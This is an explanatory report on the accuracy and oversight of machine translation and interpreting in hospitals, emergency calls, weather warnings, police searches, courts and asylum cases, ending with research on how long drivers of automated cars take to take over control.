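*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* offers some indirect evidence on this. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 medical documents into eight languages. Average similarity to the original English was almost identical whether the same model did the backtranslation (0.950) or the other models did (0.949). The paper concludes that using the same model in both directions does not noticeably inflate the scores. That is reassuring about typical sentences, but a high similarity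 score can hide a reversed instruction, and the comparison would not reveal a mistake that all four models make.

*FiRE* (2026) suggests that model checkers are more likely to fail on hard cases, where language models ranking competing translations agreed less with human judges. The models also tended to favour whichever translation appeared in a particular position, but this did not fully explain the disagreement. A hospital that asks a model to choose between two translations should therefore ask again with the order reversed, and send the sentence to a person if the answer changes.

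*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested models on clinical notes with one wrong sentence. The models often found the relevant passage but misjudged whether it was wrong. The same model could report too many errors in one language and too few in another. The errors were substituted words, not missing lines, and the notes were not translations, but the result suggests that a hospital should test a checking model separately in each language. It may also help to have the model flag suspicious passages and let a bilingual reviewer decide whether they are wrong.

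Unlike human reviewers, software checkers don't tire after half an hour or grow careless when errors are rare. They are also much easier to test. A hospital could plant 1,000 errors of the most serious kinds, such as reversed instructions, wrong doses and missing warnings, and run the checker on all of them in an afternoon. The test should also include real errors from the hospital's translation system, since planted ones may be easier to find, and correct translations, to count false alarms. A checker that catches most of the errors that human reviewers miss is worth adding even if it misses many that they catch easily.

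## Machine interpreting in hospitals, emergency calls and public warnings

Live interpreting leaves no time for human review, as Haynes (2026) points out in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*. A hospital can have a reviewer correct a discharge sheet before giving it to a patient, but the people in a live conversation have to catch errors as they talk, usually without understanding each other's language.

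### From speech to speech

Most machine interpreting uses three programs in sequence. Speech recognition converts the doctor's words into text, translation software converts the text into the patient's language, and a synthetic voice reads the result aloud. Each program works from the previous one's output, so an early mistake usually carries through to the end.

Background noise, accents and unfinished sentences cause speech recognition errors. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Google Translate transcribed "little one" as "Italy won", which ruined a whole paragraph of French. The software can also recognise every word correctly but translate one in the wrong sense. In Arabic, Urdu and Mandarin, a child's congestion was translated as a traffic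 jam. An Urdu-speaking caregiver's "2 or 3 extra" diapers came out in English as "between one and 2000 diapers".

The synthetic voice can startle people and can put a pause or stress in the wrong place. Mandarin and Urdu had no word for the wheezes a doctor hears in a child's chest, so Google Translate imitated the sound.

A human interpreter hears the same noise and accents but can interrupt. An interpreter who heard "2,000 diapers" would ask the caregiver to repeat the number. Interpreters also watch for confusion and may explain an idea that is unfamiliar in the patient's culture, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Help in any language* (2019). A developer could make the software ask for a repeat whenever its confidence is low, but this would miss errors made with high confidence, and software that receives only audio can't detect a puzzled look.

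### Trials in health care

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages from recordings of real doctors talking to patients, keeping filler words such as "um". A researcher read the passages into Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026, while trained interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators translated all the results back into English, and a clinician who did not know which came from the app judged whether the errors mattered medically. The table gives the number of passages, out of 14, with a clinically significant error.

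| Language | Google Translate | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six (84 passages) | 28 (33%) | 4 (5%) |

In one error, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who heard this could easily skip a daily medicine.

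The Burmese and Swahili figures are doubtful. The clinician was supposed to judge only passages that the researchers had already marked as wrong, yet in both languages the paper reports more clinically significant errors than wrong passages. Without those two languages, the software made clinically significant errors in 13 of 56 passages and the interpreters in 4. The passages averaged 79 words, and a doctor who paused more often might get better results. But the interpreters worked from recordings and could not ask a speaker to repeat anything, so the trial left out one of their main advantages.

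A purpose-built app did better in Spanish. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an app developed by their own university, UTHealth Houston. The app refines its speech transcript using medical vocabulary and the earlier dialogue, then translates it. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations, interpreted in both directions, without being told whether the app or a certified interpreter had produced them. The app scored 4.70 out of 5 for conveying the meaning and the interpreters 4.82, a gap within the limit the researchers had set in advance. For fluency, the app scored 3.72 and the interpreters 4.86.

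These are average ratings, which can hide a rare dangerous error, and the scripts had none of the interruptions or noise of a clinic. Singh and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found none of three commercial apps suitable for safe two-way conversation with patients. In a 2026 review, Briva-Iglesias concludes that professional interpreters remain the benchmark for complex care and that research on speech translation in health care is still limited.

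Hospitals have been cautious. Most of the Californian organisations that Haynes describes use AI for written drafts that a person checks. Asian Health Services in Oakland, whose patients speak 14 languages, is piloting AI for forms but leaves all interpreting to people. Contra Costa Health requires a person to be involved in direct communication with patients, but gives clinicians some discretion in emergencies when no interpreter is available.

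Vendors report wider use and better results. The start-up No Barrier lists more than 150 sites in 12 US states. Another start-up, Opalite Health, claims better translation quality than certified interpreters and cites a peer-reviewed study with Johns Hopkins Medicine. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients compared an AI interpreter with a human one on video. Their preferences, which are weak evidence of accuracy, depended on the situation. This account comes from Jeenie, which supplied the human interpreting and is testing its own AI interpreter.

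### Checks during the conversation

Doctors can prevent some errors by changing how they speak. Brandenberger and colleagues found that Google Translate did best with medium-length passages, because very short ones gave it too little context. A doctor should therefore give one complete instruction at a time. It also helps to say "your son" instead of "he", since the software often got pronouns wrong. Avoiding medical terms helps too. In Urdu, the software misinterpreted 10 of the 20 passages with medical terms, compared with 11 of the 81 in everyday language.

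Many translation apps show speakers a transcript, in their own language, of what the software has recognised. In early 2023, Brandenberger and colleagues measured how much this helps by having a professional interpreter play the caregiver of a feverish child and a bilingual clinician play the doctor. The two used Google Translate for 109 passages in each language and repeated a passage up to twice when the transcript showed a mistake.

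| Language | Wrong at first | Noticed in transcript | Corrected by repeating | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 22 | 19 | 7 |
| French | 15 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Urdu | 22 | 11 | 4 | 18 |
| Arabic | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Mandarin | 17 | 5 | 3 | 14 |

The detection rate was 85% in Spanish but 29% in Mandarin. The transcript exposes recognition errors, which were common in Spanish. Most of the Mandarin errors arose in translation, after the software had recognised the words correctly, so the speaker saw nothing wrong. The software has changed since 2023, but a source-language transcript still can't reveal a translation error. Patients who are ill or read poorly would probably notice fewer errors than these testers did.

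A doctor may catch translation errors by asking the patient to repeat the instruction in their own words, a method known as teach-back. If the doctor asks, "When will you take this tablet?", a patient who heard the garbled headache instruction might answer, "On mornings when my head doesn't hurt," and the doctor would know that something had gone wrong. If the doctor asked, "Do you understand?", the patient would probably say yes. Even a yes can be mistranslated from Spanish, because "sí" (yes) sounds like "si" (if), and that confusion caused most of the Spanish errors that the transcript did not reveal.

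It matters that patients answer in their own words, because the same software translates the answer back. If a patient only repeats a mistranslated phrase, the return translation can hide the error, as backtranslation can. Teach-back also checks only what the doctor asks about, so a patient can describe the dose correctly without having heard the warning about alcohol. Feinberg and colleagues recommend teach-back even with human interpreters, who also make mistakes.

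### Calling an interpreter and keeping a record

Some automated interpreters have a button that brings a human interpreter into the conversation. LanguageLine, a large interpreting company, sells one, according to Haynes. The button helps only if someone realises they need it. Feinberg and colleagues cite a study of live consultations through translation software. Health professionals in the study said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of cases but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%, so many of them evidently carried on despite their doubts.

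Singh and colleagues propose that the software also call an interpreter automatically when its confidence is low, a term is ambiguous, or the conversation turns to a major decision or an emotional subject. They did not test these triggers. A hospital could rely less on them by deciding beforehand that certain conversations, such as those about consent to surgery or a cancer diagnosis, start with a human interpreter.

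A human interpreter also has to be available. At Contra Costa Health, staff told Haynes about dropped calls, outdated equipment and patients in labour whose languages even the outside interpreting service could not cover. Before relying on a button that calls an interpreter, a hospital should test it overnight and in the rarer languages its patients speak.

A saved transcript lets an interpreter who joins late see what the patient has already heard. It also lets a qualified translator do the check that US health rules require after emergency use, so that staff can tell the patient about any errors. The hospital should keep the audio too, if privacy rules allow, because a reviewer who has only the text may not notice where the software misheard the speaker.

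### Emergency calls

When a caller speaks little English, a US emergency dispatcher traditionally adds a telephone interpreter to the line to relay questions. Translation software can start translating before the interpreter answers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) describes services that recognise the caller's language and translate speech or text messages into English in real time.

New Orleans adopted such a system from the software company Carbyne. According to the Orleans Parish Communication District, call takers first used it to read a live translation of the caller's words, but still brought in a certified interpreter to ask further questions and give instructions. Route Fifty's *AI-driven 911 translation saves first responders time, money* (2023) reports that by October 2023 the district had moved to a version that translates in both directions.

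Most figures on speed come from companies that sell the software. Prepared says interpreters sometimes take several minutes to join a call. Intrado claims to show a translated transcript in under 10 seconds and to save more than 30 seconds a call. In *Translation*, Carbyne claims that its product saves an average of five minutes. That is hard to reconcile with an account of the same product in CIO Influence, which puts the average emergency call at about two minutes and the average call with a live interpreter at about six. Saving five minutes would cut the interpreted call to about one minute, half the length of an ordinary call. An emergency centre would do better to time its own calls than to rely on these figures.

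Independently measured error rates for translated emergency calls are hard to find. LanguageLine's *Language access AI why humans matter in 911 dispatch* argues that current AI often struggles with the noise and stress of these calls, but the company makes money from human interpreting.

### One call by both routes

Suppose a Mandarin speaker calls because her father has collapsed. The call taker needs to know what happened and where before sending an ambulance. If each question takes 5 seconds and each answer 10, the two questions and their answers would take 30 seconds in English.

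The interpreter in this example takes two minutes to join and then repeats everything in the other language. The software takes 10 seconds to detect Mandarin and another 10 to translate each message, close to the 9.7 seconds Singh and colleagues measured for their hospital app. It plays the questions aloud and shows the answers on the call taker's screen.

| Step | Telephone interpreter | Software |
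|---|---|---|
| Connecting, or detecting the language | 120 s | 10 s |
| Saying two questions and two answers | 30 s | 30 s |
| Interpreter repeats all four | 30 s | None |
| Software translates all four | None | 40 s |
| Software plays the two questions | None | 10 s |
| Total before sending an ambulance | 180 s | 90 s |

Compared with a call in English, an interpreter adds 150 seconds and the software adds 60. With these timings, the software is faster whenever an interpreter takes more than 30 seconds to join. Neither option meets the US fire-protection standard that Prepared cites, under which centres should process 90% of urgent calls within 60 seconds.

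The software is likely to make more errors than the interpreter. If, for example, the software gets 5% of these short messages wrong and the interpreter 1%, the chance of at least one error in four messages is about 19% with the software and 4% with the interpreter. The most dangerous error may be a wrong house number. In the test by Brandenberger and colleagues, Google Translate tended to confuse 4 and 10 in Mandarin, especially when the speaker used a Taiwanese dialect. A caller on an ordinary phone line has no transcript to check.

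If a wrong address delays the ambulance by 10 minutes, a 5% error rate adds an average of 30 seconds per call, and a 1% rate adds 6. The software is still faster on average, because it saves 90 seconds per call and its extra address errors add back only 24. It would be slower if it got more than 16% of addresses wrong. But even at 5%, one caller in 20 has an ambulance sent to the wrong house, so the call taker should read the address back. It makes sense to do this while the ambulance is on its way, so that the check doesn't delay it.

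The centre could also have a professional record its standard opening questions in each common language. Playing the recordings would save 20 seconds of translation and limit the software's errors to the callers' answers.

An interpreter saves more time the longer the call lasts, because each further question and answer takes 30 seconds through an interpreter and 40 through the software. The difference adds up if a relative giving chest compressions needs constant correction. The call taker should therefore request an interpreter at once and use the software until one joins, much as New Orleans did at first.

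### Weather warnings

A public warning goes to many people at once, and most of them have no way to ask questions. The US National Weather Service used to translate its forecasts and warnings by hand, which it called labour-intensive and unsustainable (O'Malley, 2025, *National Weather Service no longer translating products, putting non-English speakers at risk*). In October 2023 it announced that its forecasters were working with Lilt, an AI company, to train software on weather terms in Spanish and simplified Chinese (The Spokesman-Review, *National Weather Service halts automated translation for alerts*). The agency later added Vietnamese, French and Samoan.

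In early April 2025 the contract with Lilt lapsed and the translations stopped. On 24 April the agency's parent body, NOAA, said the translations would resume by 28 April, according to Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025). The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that the agency had reinstated the contract. It is unclear whether the service has run without interruption since.

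During the interruption, someone who relied on warnings in Vietnamese and received none couldn't tell whether the weather was safe or the translation service was down. No accuracy test would detect this failure. The agency could guard against it by sending a short notice in each language whenever translations stop, and by keeping a second way to issue the most urgent warnings.

Pre-approved templates could provide that second way. A professional translates a set of fixed sentences in advance, and the forecaster picks the ones that apply and fills in the place and time. Twenty sentences about hazards and 10 about what to do can be combined into 200 different warnings, but the professional translates only 30 sentences into each language. The agency's five languages would require 150 translations, few enough for a second translator to check every one.

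Templates let translators review the wording before an emergency, when there is time, and they keep working if a software contract lapses. But a forecaster can still choose the wrong sentence, and a place name or date may need a different grammatical form once it is inserted. Translators should therefore test complete warnings, not just separate sentences. Templates also can't describe something nobody planned for, such as a bridge that has just collapsed on the evacuation route. The agency could use software to translate that detail and keep the approved wording for the evacuation instruction. A hurricane forecast days before landfall leaves time for a person to review even the unusual parts, but a tornado warning usually doesn't.

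### When an imperfect machine is better than waiting

Supporters of machine interpreting argue that the alternative is often silence, gestures or a frightened child interpreting for a parent. A rough translation now may help a patient who can't breathe more than an excellent one in 20 minutes. Singh and colleagues think their app could help in urgent or after-hours care when an interpreter is delayed. *Beyond translation* reports that patients often find even imperfect machine interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry more about errors.

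This argument is strong when delay is dangerous and someone is likely to notice a mistake. A doctor who asks where it hurts can compare the translated answer with where the patient points. The argument is much weaker for consent to a planned operation, because waiting an hour usually does little harm and a misunderstanding may not be discovered until after the surgery. Reassurance can even be harmful if it stops a patient from asking for an interpreter.

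The argument also depends on the language. If the software is wrong as often as it appeared to be in Burmese, a patient may be safer with a gesture to wait than with a confident-sounding instruction to take the wrong medicine. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes that hospitals decide in advance which failures would rule a system out, however good its average performance. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital decides not to deploy software that misses a warning sign a Somali-speaking patient reports after surgery. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

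Software meant to cover the wait for an interpreter can also become permanent. If it works well enough on most nights, managers may stop paying for night interpreters, leaving no one to take over from it. *AI Interpreting in Healthcare 2026* surveyed 123 people in health care for Boostlingo, which sells both AI and human interpreting. About eight in ten leaders accepted AI for scheduling and billing with a human interpreter as backup, but far fewer accepted it for emergencies. A hospital that allows the software in emergencies should record each use, when staff requested an interpreter and when one joined. If interpreters stop joining, the hospital can no longer justify the software as a way to cover the wait.

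## Machine translation in police work, courts and asylum cases

A driver who says yes when a police officer asks to do a search may be giving up the right to refuse it. If software translated the question, a judge may have to decide months later whether the driver understood it.

In the US, police can search a car without a warrant if the driver freely consents or if police have probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. When a search breaks these rules, a court can suppress the evidence, which stops prosecutors from using it.

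### A search on Interstate 70

At about 3 am on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. According to the US District Court for the District of Kansas in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud.

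Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora was on his way to see an uncle, that the car belonged to his girlfriend and that he had $7,700 in cash. By his own account, Wolting then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. He remembered the answer as "yeah, yeah, go". He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine in the car.

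The patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody had kept the typed questions or their Spanish translations. The court had to rely on a reconstruction, in which Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* usually means to look for something, and translating the question back into English gave "Can I find the car?" The reconstruction may not match the original translation, because Google could have changed its software in the seven and a half months between the stop and the hearing.

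Cruz-Zamora might have guessed what Wolting meant, since the car was parked in front of them and they didn't need to look for it. But just before Cruz-Zamora seemed to agree, Wolting had asked him in English whether he understood, and he had said no. The recording then has typing, followed by "Ah, okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody could show what question he was answering. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when he said he did not understand.

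Prosecutors had to prove that Cruz-Zamora's consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and Judge Carlos Murguia ruled that they had not. Cruz-Zamora had stood by the road during the search without protesting, but he testified that he did not know he had a choice.

### Why good faith did not save the evidence

Courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer acted in good faith, because they suppress evidence mainly to deter police misconduct. The exception usually covers officers who reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake.

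Prosecutors argued that the mistake was Google's. They added that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter's work either. That is true, but an interpreter can notice when the listener is confused and can later tell the court what they said.

Murguia thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to a search, especially when more reliable options existed. Wolting agreed that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, but he had not known he could call one, and his department had no policy against the software. The department could probably have avoided the problem by giving its troopers an interpreter's phone number and a rule about when to call it.

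### Searches that courts upheld

In *United States v. Garcia-Garcia* (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result. Kevin Finn, a Nebraska investigator, suspected that a suitcase at an Omaha bus station contained drugs. He used a phone app to ask its owner, Adan Garcia-Garcia, for permission to search his *bolsa*, or bag, and Garcia-Garcia said yes. The suitcase contained heroin.

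Garcia-Garcia argued that he had agreed only to a search of a small cloth bag he had left on the bus. A Spanish-language expert testified that people would not usually call a suitcase a *bolsa*, though they might if the context made the meaning clear. Two of the three judges thought the context did make it clear. Finn had pointed to the luggage ticket when he first used the word, and Garcia-Garcia had answered all five of the app's questions sensibly. Beside the bus, Finn pointed at the suitcase and asked "¿permite?", intending "may I?", and Garcia-Garcia raised his hands and nodded.

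Judge Kelly disagreed. Garcia-Garcia had started towards the bus, where his cloth bag was, which suggested that he and Finn meant different bags. Finn had a Spanish consent form but did not use it, and he could not later recall exactly what he had asked through the app. After the arrest, Finn used the same app to explain the right to remain silent, and it caused so much confusion that he decided he needed an interpreter. In the video of the moment by the bus, Kelly saw a quick shake of the head, not a nod.

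The two courts answered different questions. Murguia was hearing the evidence for the first time and concentrated on whether Cruz-Zamora had understood. The Eighth Circuit asked whether a reasonable officer would have believed that Garcia-Garcia understood, and it would overturn the lower court's findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong.

The exact wording of the translation mattered less than the surrounding events. The Eighth Circuit cited an earlier case, *United States v. Leiva*, in which an officer had asked "¿Puedo buscar su coche?", almost the same flawed sentence as in the Kansas case. The *Leiva* judges upheld the search because the car was right there, so the driver could not have thought the officer wanted help finding it. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes a Texas case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*, that also involved the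 word *buscar*. The trooper in that case had first asked in English while pointing at the trunk, and the driver had opened it.

The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld a search in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025). A Kentucky trooper had typed his questions and shown the driver the Spanish translation. The driver answered in English without apparent confusion, and nodded when the trooper asked to search the car. The driver's lawyers produced screenshots in which Google Translate turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register", but the judges found no evidence that this had happened during the stop.

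### What convinces a judge

Judges consider all the circumstances together, but some matter more than others. Opening the trunk is stronger evidence of understanding than a nod, because someone who misunderstood the question would be unlikely to do it. Repeatedly saying "I don't understand" counts heavily against consent. The evidence of consent is also stronger if the officer points at the thing to be searched, or rephrases the question and asks for confirmation.

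Courts also give weight to sensible answers to earlier questions, although these are weak evidence that the software translated the crucial one correctly. "Where are you going?" is easy to translate, and its answer is easy to recognise. Suppose the software translates 95% of an officer's questions correctly and its errors are independent. After five correct translations, the chance that it mistranslates the request to search is still 5%.

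In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania refused to assume that Google Translate had worked at the crucial moment just because it generally worked. A state police corporal had spoken into the app, and at one point its translation said that the driver's boyfriend, who drove a truck, "is a trailer". The corporal later said he would like to search the car, "okay?", and the app seems to have translated "search" as *registrar*.

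*Registrar* can mean "to register", but it is also an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a bag or a car, so the app may have chosen a good word, as it may have done in the Kentucky screenshots. But the prosecutors called no witness to explain the word, and Judge Matthew Brann would not accept their own explanation. According to an FBI linguist's transcript, the app had also turned the request into a statement that the corporal liked to search the car, which a driver could easily take as an order. Brann ruled that the driver had not consented.

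Brann wrote that when no translator is available, the apparent "gold standard" is an accurately translated consent form, which the driver reads and signs. The police can have a professional translate the form once, as a hospital does with its standard sheets, and the signed copy records exactly what the driver read. The translation still needs checking. Brann cites a Tennessee case in which a form had so many translation mistakes that it made no sense. A form is also little use to a driver who can't read, or who reads a language in which the police have no form.

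An officer without a form could use teach-back, a method from medicine, and ask the driver, "What am I asking to do?" A driver who answers "Look inside my car" has understood the request. The officer should also explain that the driver can say no, because a driver can understand the request and still think it is an order.

### Mistakes that never reach a judge

Courts review these translations only after the search, and usually only when police have found something, because otherwise there is no evidence to challenge. Drivers could still complain if police found nothing, but those who misunderstood the question may not know they were free to refuse.

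A police chief can't learn how often translation software fails from a short list of court cases, because many misunderstandings may never reach a judge. As an invented example, suppose officers use a translation app to ask 1,000 drivers for consent to search their cars, and 50 of those who seem to agree have misunderstood. If officers find something illegal in one car in five, 10 of those 50 drivers face charges. If half of the 10 challenge the search, judges hear about 5 of the 50 misunderstandings.

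A misunderstanding may also make no difference to the outcome. In Pennsylvania, the driver's false identification and other signs of drug trafficking gave the corporal probable cause. Brann therefore admitted the fentanyl from her car as evidence, even though she had not consented to the search.

A police force can learn more by reviewing a random sample of stops, as Mellinger and Solensten (2026) did in *Mind the Gap* for one agency in Washington state, where many residents speak Spanish. They watched body-camera footage of 84 traffic stops, 43 of which involved a language barrier. Officers used basic Spanish phrases in 34 of the 43, passengers or other civilians as interpreters in nine, bilingual colleagues in four and Google Translate in three, sometimes using more than one method in the same stop. Nobody called the telephone interpreting service.

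The agency paid for that service, but officers said in interviews that it took time to connect, that traffic drowned out the interpreter and that the call distracted them from the people in the car. One officer used Google Translate to give warnings but called a Spanish-speaking colleague before issuing a ticket or making an arrest. Another had noticed that some drivers say "sí" to every question to keep the conversation going, and took that as a sign to try something else.

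In the three stops with Google Translate, the drivers seemed to understand why the officer had stopped them, though all three stops also involved gestures, basic Spanish or a human interpreter. Three stops are far too few to estimate an error rate. A police force could estimate it by having bilingual reviewers check a larger random sample of stops, including those where a search found nothing.

### What to keep

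Missing records can hurt either side. In Kansas, prosecutors had to prove consent and could not show what Cruz-Zamora had read. In Kentucky, the lack of any evidence of a mistranslation counted against the driver, and a defendant can hardly produce such evidence if nobody has kept the translation. A force that uses translation software should keep at least the following:

| Record | Why a court may need it |
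|---|---|
| The officer's exact words, typed or spoken | Neither Wolting nor Finn could say exactly what he had asked |
| The translation as the person saw or heard it | The Kansas court had only a reconstruction |
| The person's reply in the original language, with any translation of it | A linguist can check whether "trailer" was the driver's mistake or the app's |
| The name and version of the system, the language settings and the time | Someone can then test the same version, if it still exists |
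| Video with sound | Gestures and hesitation affect whether a judge believes that the person understood |

The provider of an online translation service may change the model without announcing a new version number, so saving the output matters more than being able to run the software again. Officers at the roadside will forget to take screenshots, so it is better to use an app that automatically saves every exchange with the body-camera footage.

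The records still need a witness to explain them. The Pennsylvania prosecutors had a recording and a full transcript, but Brann disregarded the transcript's English translations of the Spanish because the FBI linguist did not testify about how she had made them. A transcript produced entirely by software would probably need at least as much support from a qualified witness.

### Court forms and testimony

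Software can draft translations of a court's forms and web pages, and a translator can then approve the wording once, as with a hospital's standard documents. Deadlines need particular care, because someone who misreads one can lose a case without being heard.

Courts have no time for such a review during testimony. Rule 604 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear or affirm to translate truly. Software cannot take an oath, and a lawyer cannot question it about its word choices. The Court Interpreters Act also gives preference to certified interpreters in cases that the federal government brings.

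Rules on written evidence focus on who is responsible for the translation. US immigration courts require every foreign-language document to come with an English translation and a certificate signed by the translator, stating that they are competent and the translation is accurate. This wording does not bar translators from post-editing a machine translation, but a person must take responsibility for the result.

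### Asylum applications and interviews

Asylum seekers often have few documents to support their claims, so the outcome depends largely on whether officials believe them. They may tell their story in a written application, in an interview and again before a judge, and officials compare the versions. US law lets a judge consider any inconsistency when assessing credibility, even one that is not central to the claim.

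A small translation error can seriously damage an asylum claim. If software reads 4/3 as 3 April in the application and an interpreter correctly says 4 March at the hearing, the applicant appears to have changed the date of an attack. Two English spellings of one name can look like two people. Each translation may read well by itself, so the official sees only the contradiction and may blame the applicant.

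Rest of World, a technology news site, described such a case in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). A Pashto-speaking woman had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to say that other people were there. A US court rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. A translator who later reviewed the papers found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

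Other reports show that officials use machine translation but not how often it affects their decisions. ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* describes an internal US Citizenship and Immigration Services manual that covers using machine translation to help decide whether to admit refugees. *Faulty Translations Jeopardize Asylum Applications*, a summary of Guardian reporting, says the US government promised human translators to asylum seekers with limited English but did not always provide them. The article also claims that tiny errors frequently lead to rejections. Testing that claim would require knowing how many applications relied on machine translation and how many of those failed because of it.

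Officials could catch some of these errors at little expense by checking the translation whenever they find a contradiction. A qualified translator would compare the disputed sentence with the original, and the applicant could explain it before anyone decided the claim. This works only if someone has kept the original statement. It would also miss errors that create no contradiction, such as a dropped sentence about a threat, so an interpreter should also read the whole application back to the applicant before the interview.

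### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including systems that help officials examine asylum applications, police assess the reliability of evidence, or judges interpret facts and law. The list of high-risk uses does not mention translation, and the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that can fall outside the high-risk class. Translating an asylum interview is harder to class as preparatory, because the official judges the applicant's credibility from the translated words.

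Article 14 covers human oversight. It requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

An officer who speaks only one of the two languages can close a translation app, but usually can't tell when its output is wrong. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For translation, that seems to require someone who knows both languages, at least when a decision depends on the exact words.

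These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to the police, asylum and court uses above from 2 December 2027.

The Act will also require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for a criminal case. Cruz-Zamora asked the Kansas court to suppress the evidence six months and nine days after the trooper stopped him. A police force that deleted its logs after six months would already have lost the translation he was challenging.

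## Keeping a driver ready to take over

A driver using Level 2 driver assistance often has to step in with no warning, while a Level 3 driver may be looking away when the car signals them to take over. A driver who looks up from a film at 110 km/h has to work out what is happening while the car keeps moving, whereas an interpreter who joins a conversation late can ask what people have said so far.

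### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a driver on a motorway is reading a message on their phone when the car detects a stopped lorry and sounds an alarm. The driver has to notice the alarm, look at the road, understand that the lorry is stationary, and check whether the next lane is free. Then they have to put the phone down, return their hands and feet to the controls, and brake or steer.

An alarm mainly helps drivers notice sooner that they need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the alarm. A Level 2 driver may not get an alarm, because the system often hasn't detected the hazard, and must then notice the hazard without help.

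### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after the alarm or the start of the hazard. The 520 average times they reported had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

At 110 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres every second, so it travels about 92 metres during a three-second takeover. By then the driver has only started to brake. Even with hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about another 67 metres to stop.

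Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions. In their baseline case, a driver using Level 3 or higher automation is doing something visual, such as reading from a fixed screen, and hears an alarm in an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows differs from the baseline in one condition.

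| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 66 m |
| Level 2 | 1.62 s | 50 m |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 60 m |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s | 79 m |
| No audible alarm | 2.66 s | 81 m |
| Device in the driver's hand | 2.71 s | 83 m |
| Little urgency | 3.43 s | 105 m |

Reviews differ on how much alarms help. Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request shortened the average takeover time by 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of the overall mean. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7% reduction.

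Drivers on the road may well be slower than these figures suggest. In the experiments, people responded about one second faster the second time they had to take over. A commuter who last had to take over months ago is more like someone doing it for the first time. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone. And a quick takeover isn't always safe, since some drivers under pressure braked or steered too sharply.

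Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 would take more than 6.6 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 200 metres, and one in 1,000 would take more than 9.2 seconds. The curve doesn't allow for a driver who has fallen asleep. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look more responsive than they were.

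Zhang and colleagues therefore caution against using their results to set a safe time limit. They cite one earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. UN Regulation No. 157, which European countries apply to Level 3 systems, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts slowing to a stop. The system has to detect the problem early enough to give the driver that time, and at 110 km/h the car travels about 306 metres in 10 seconds.

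### Monitoring the driver

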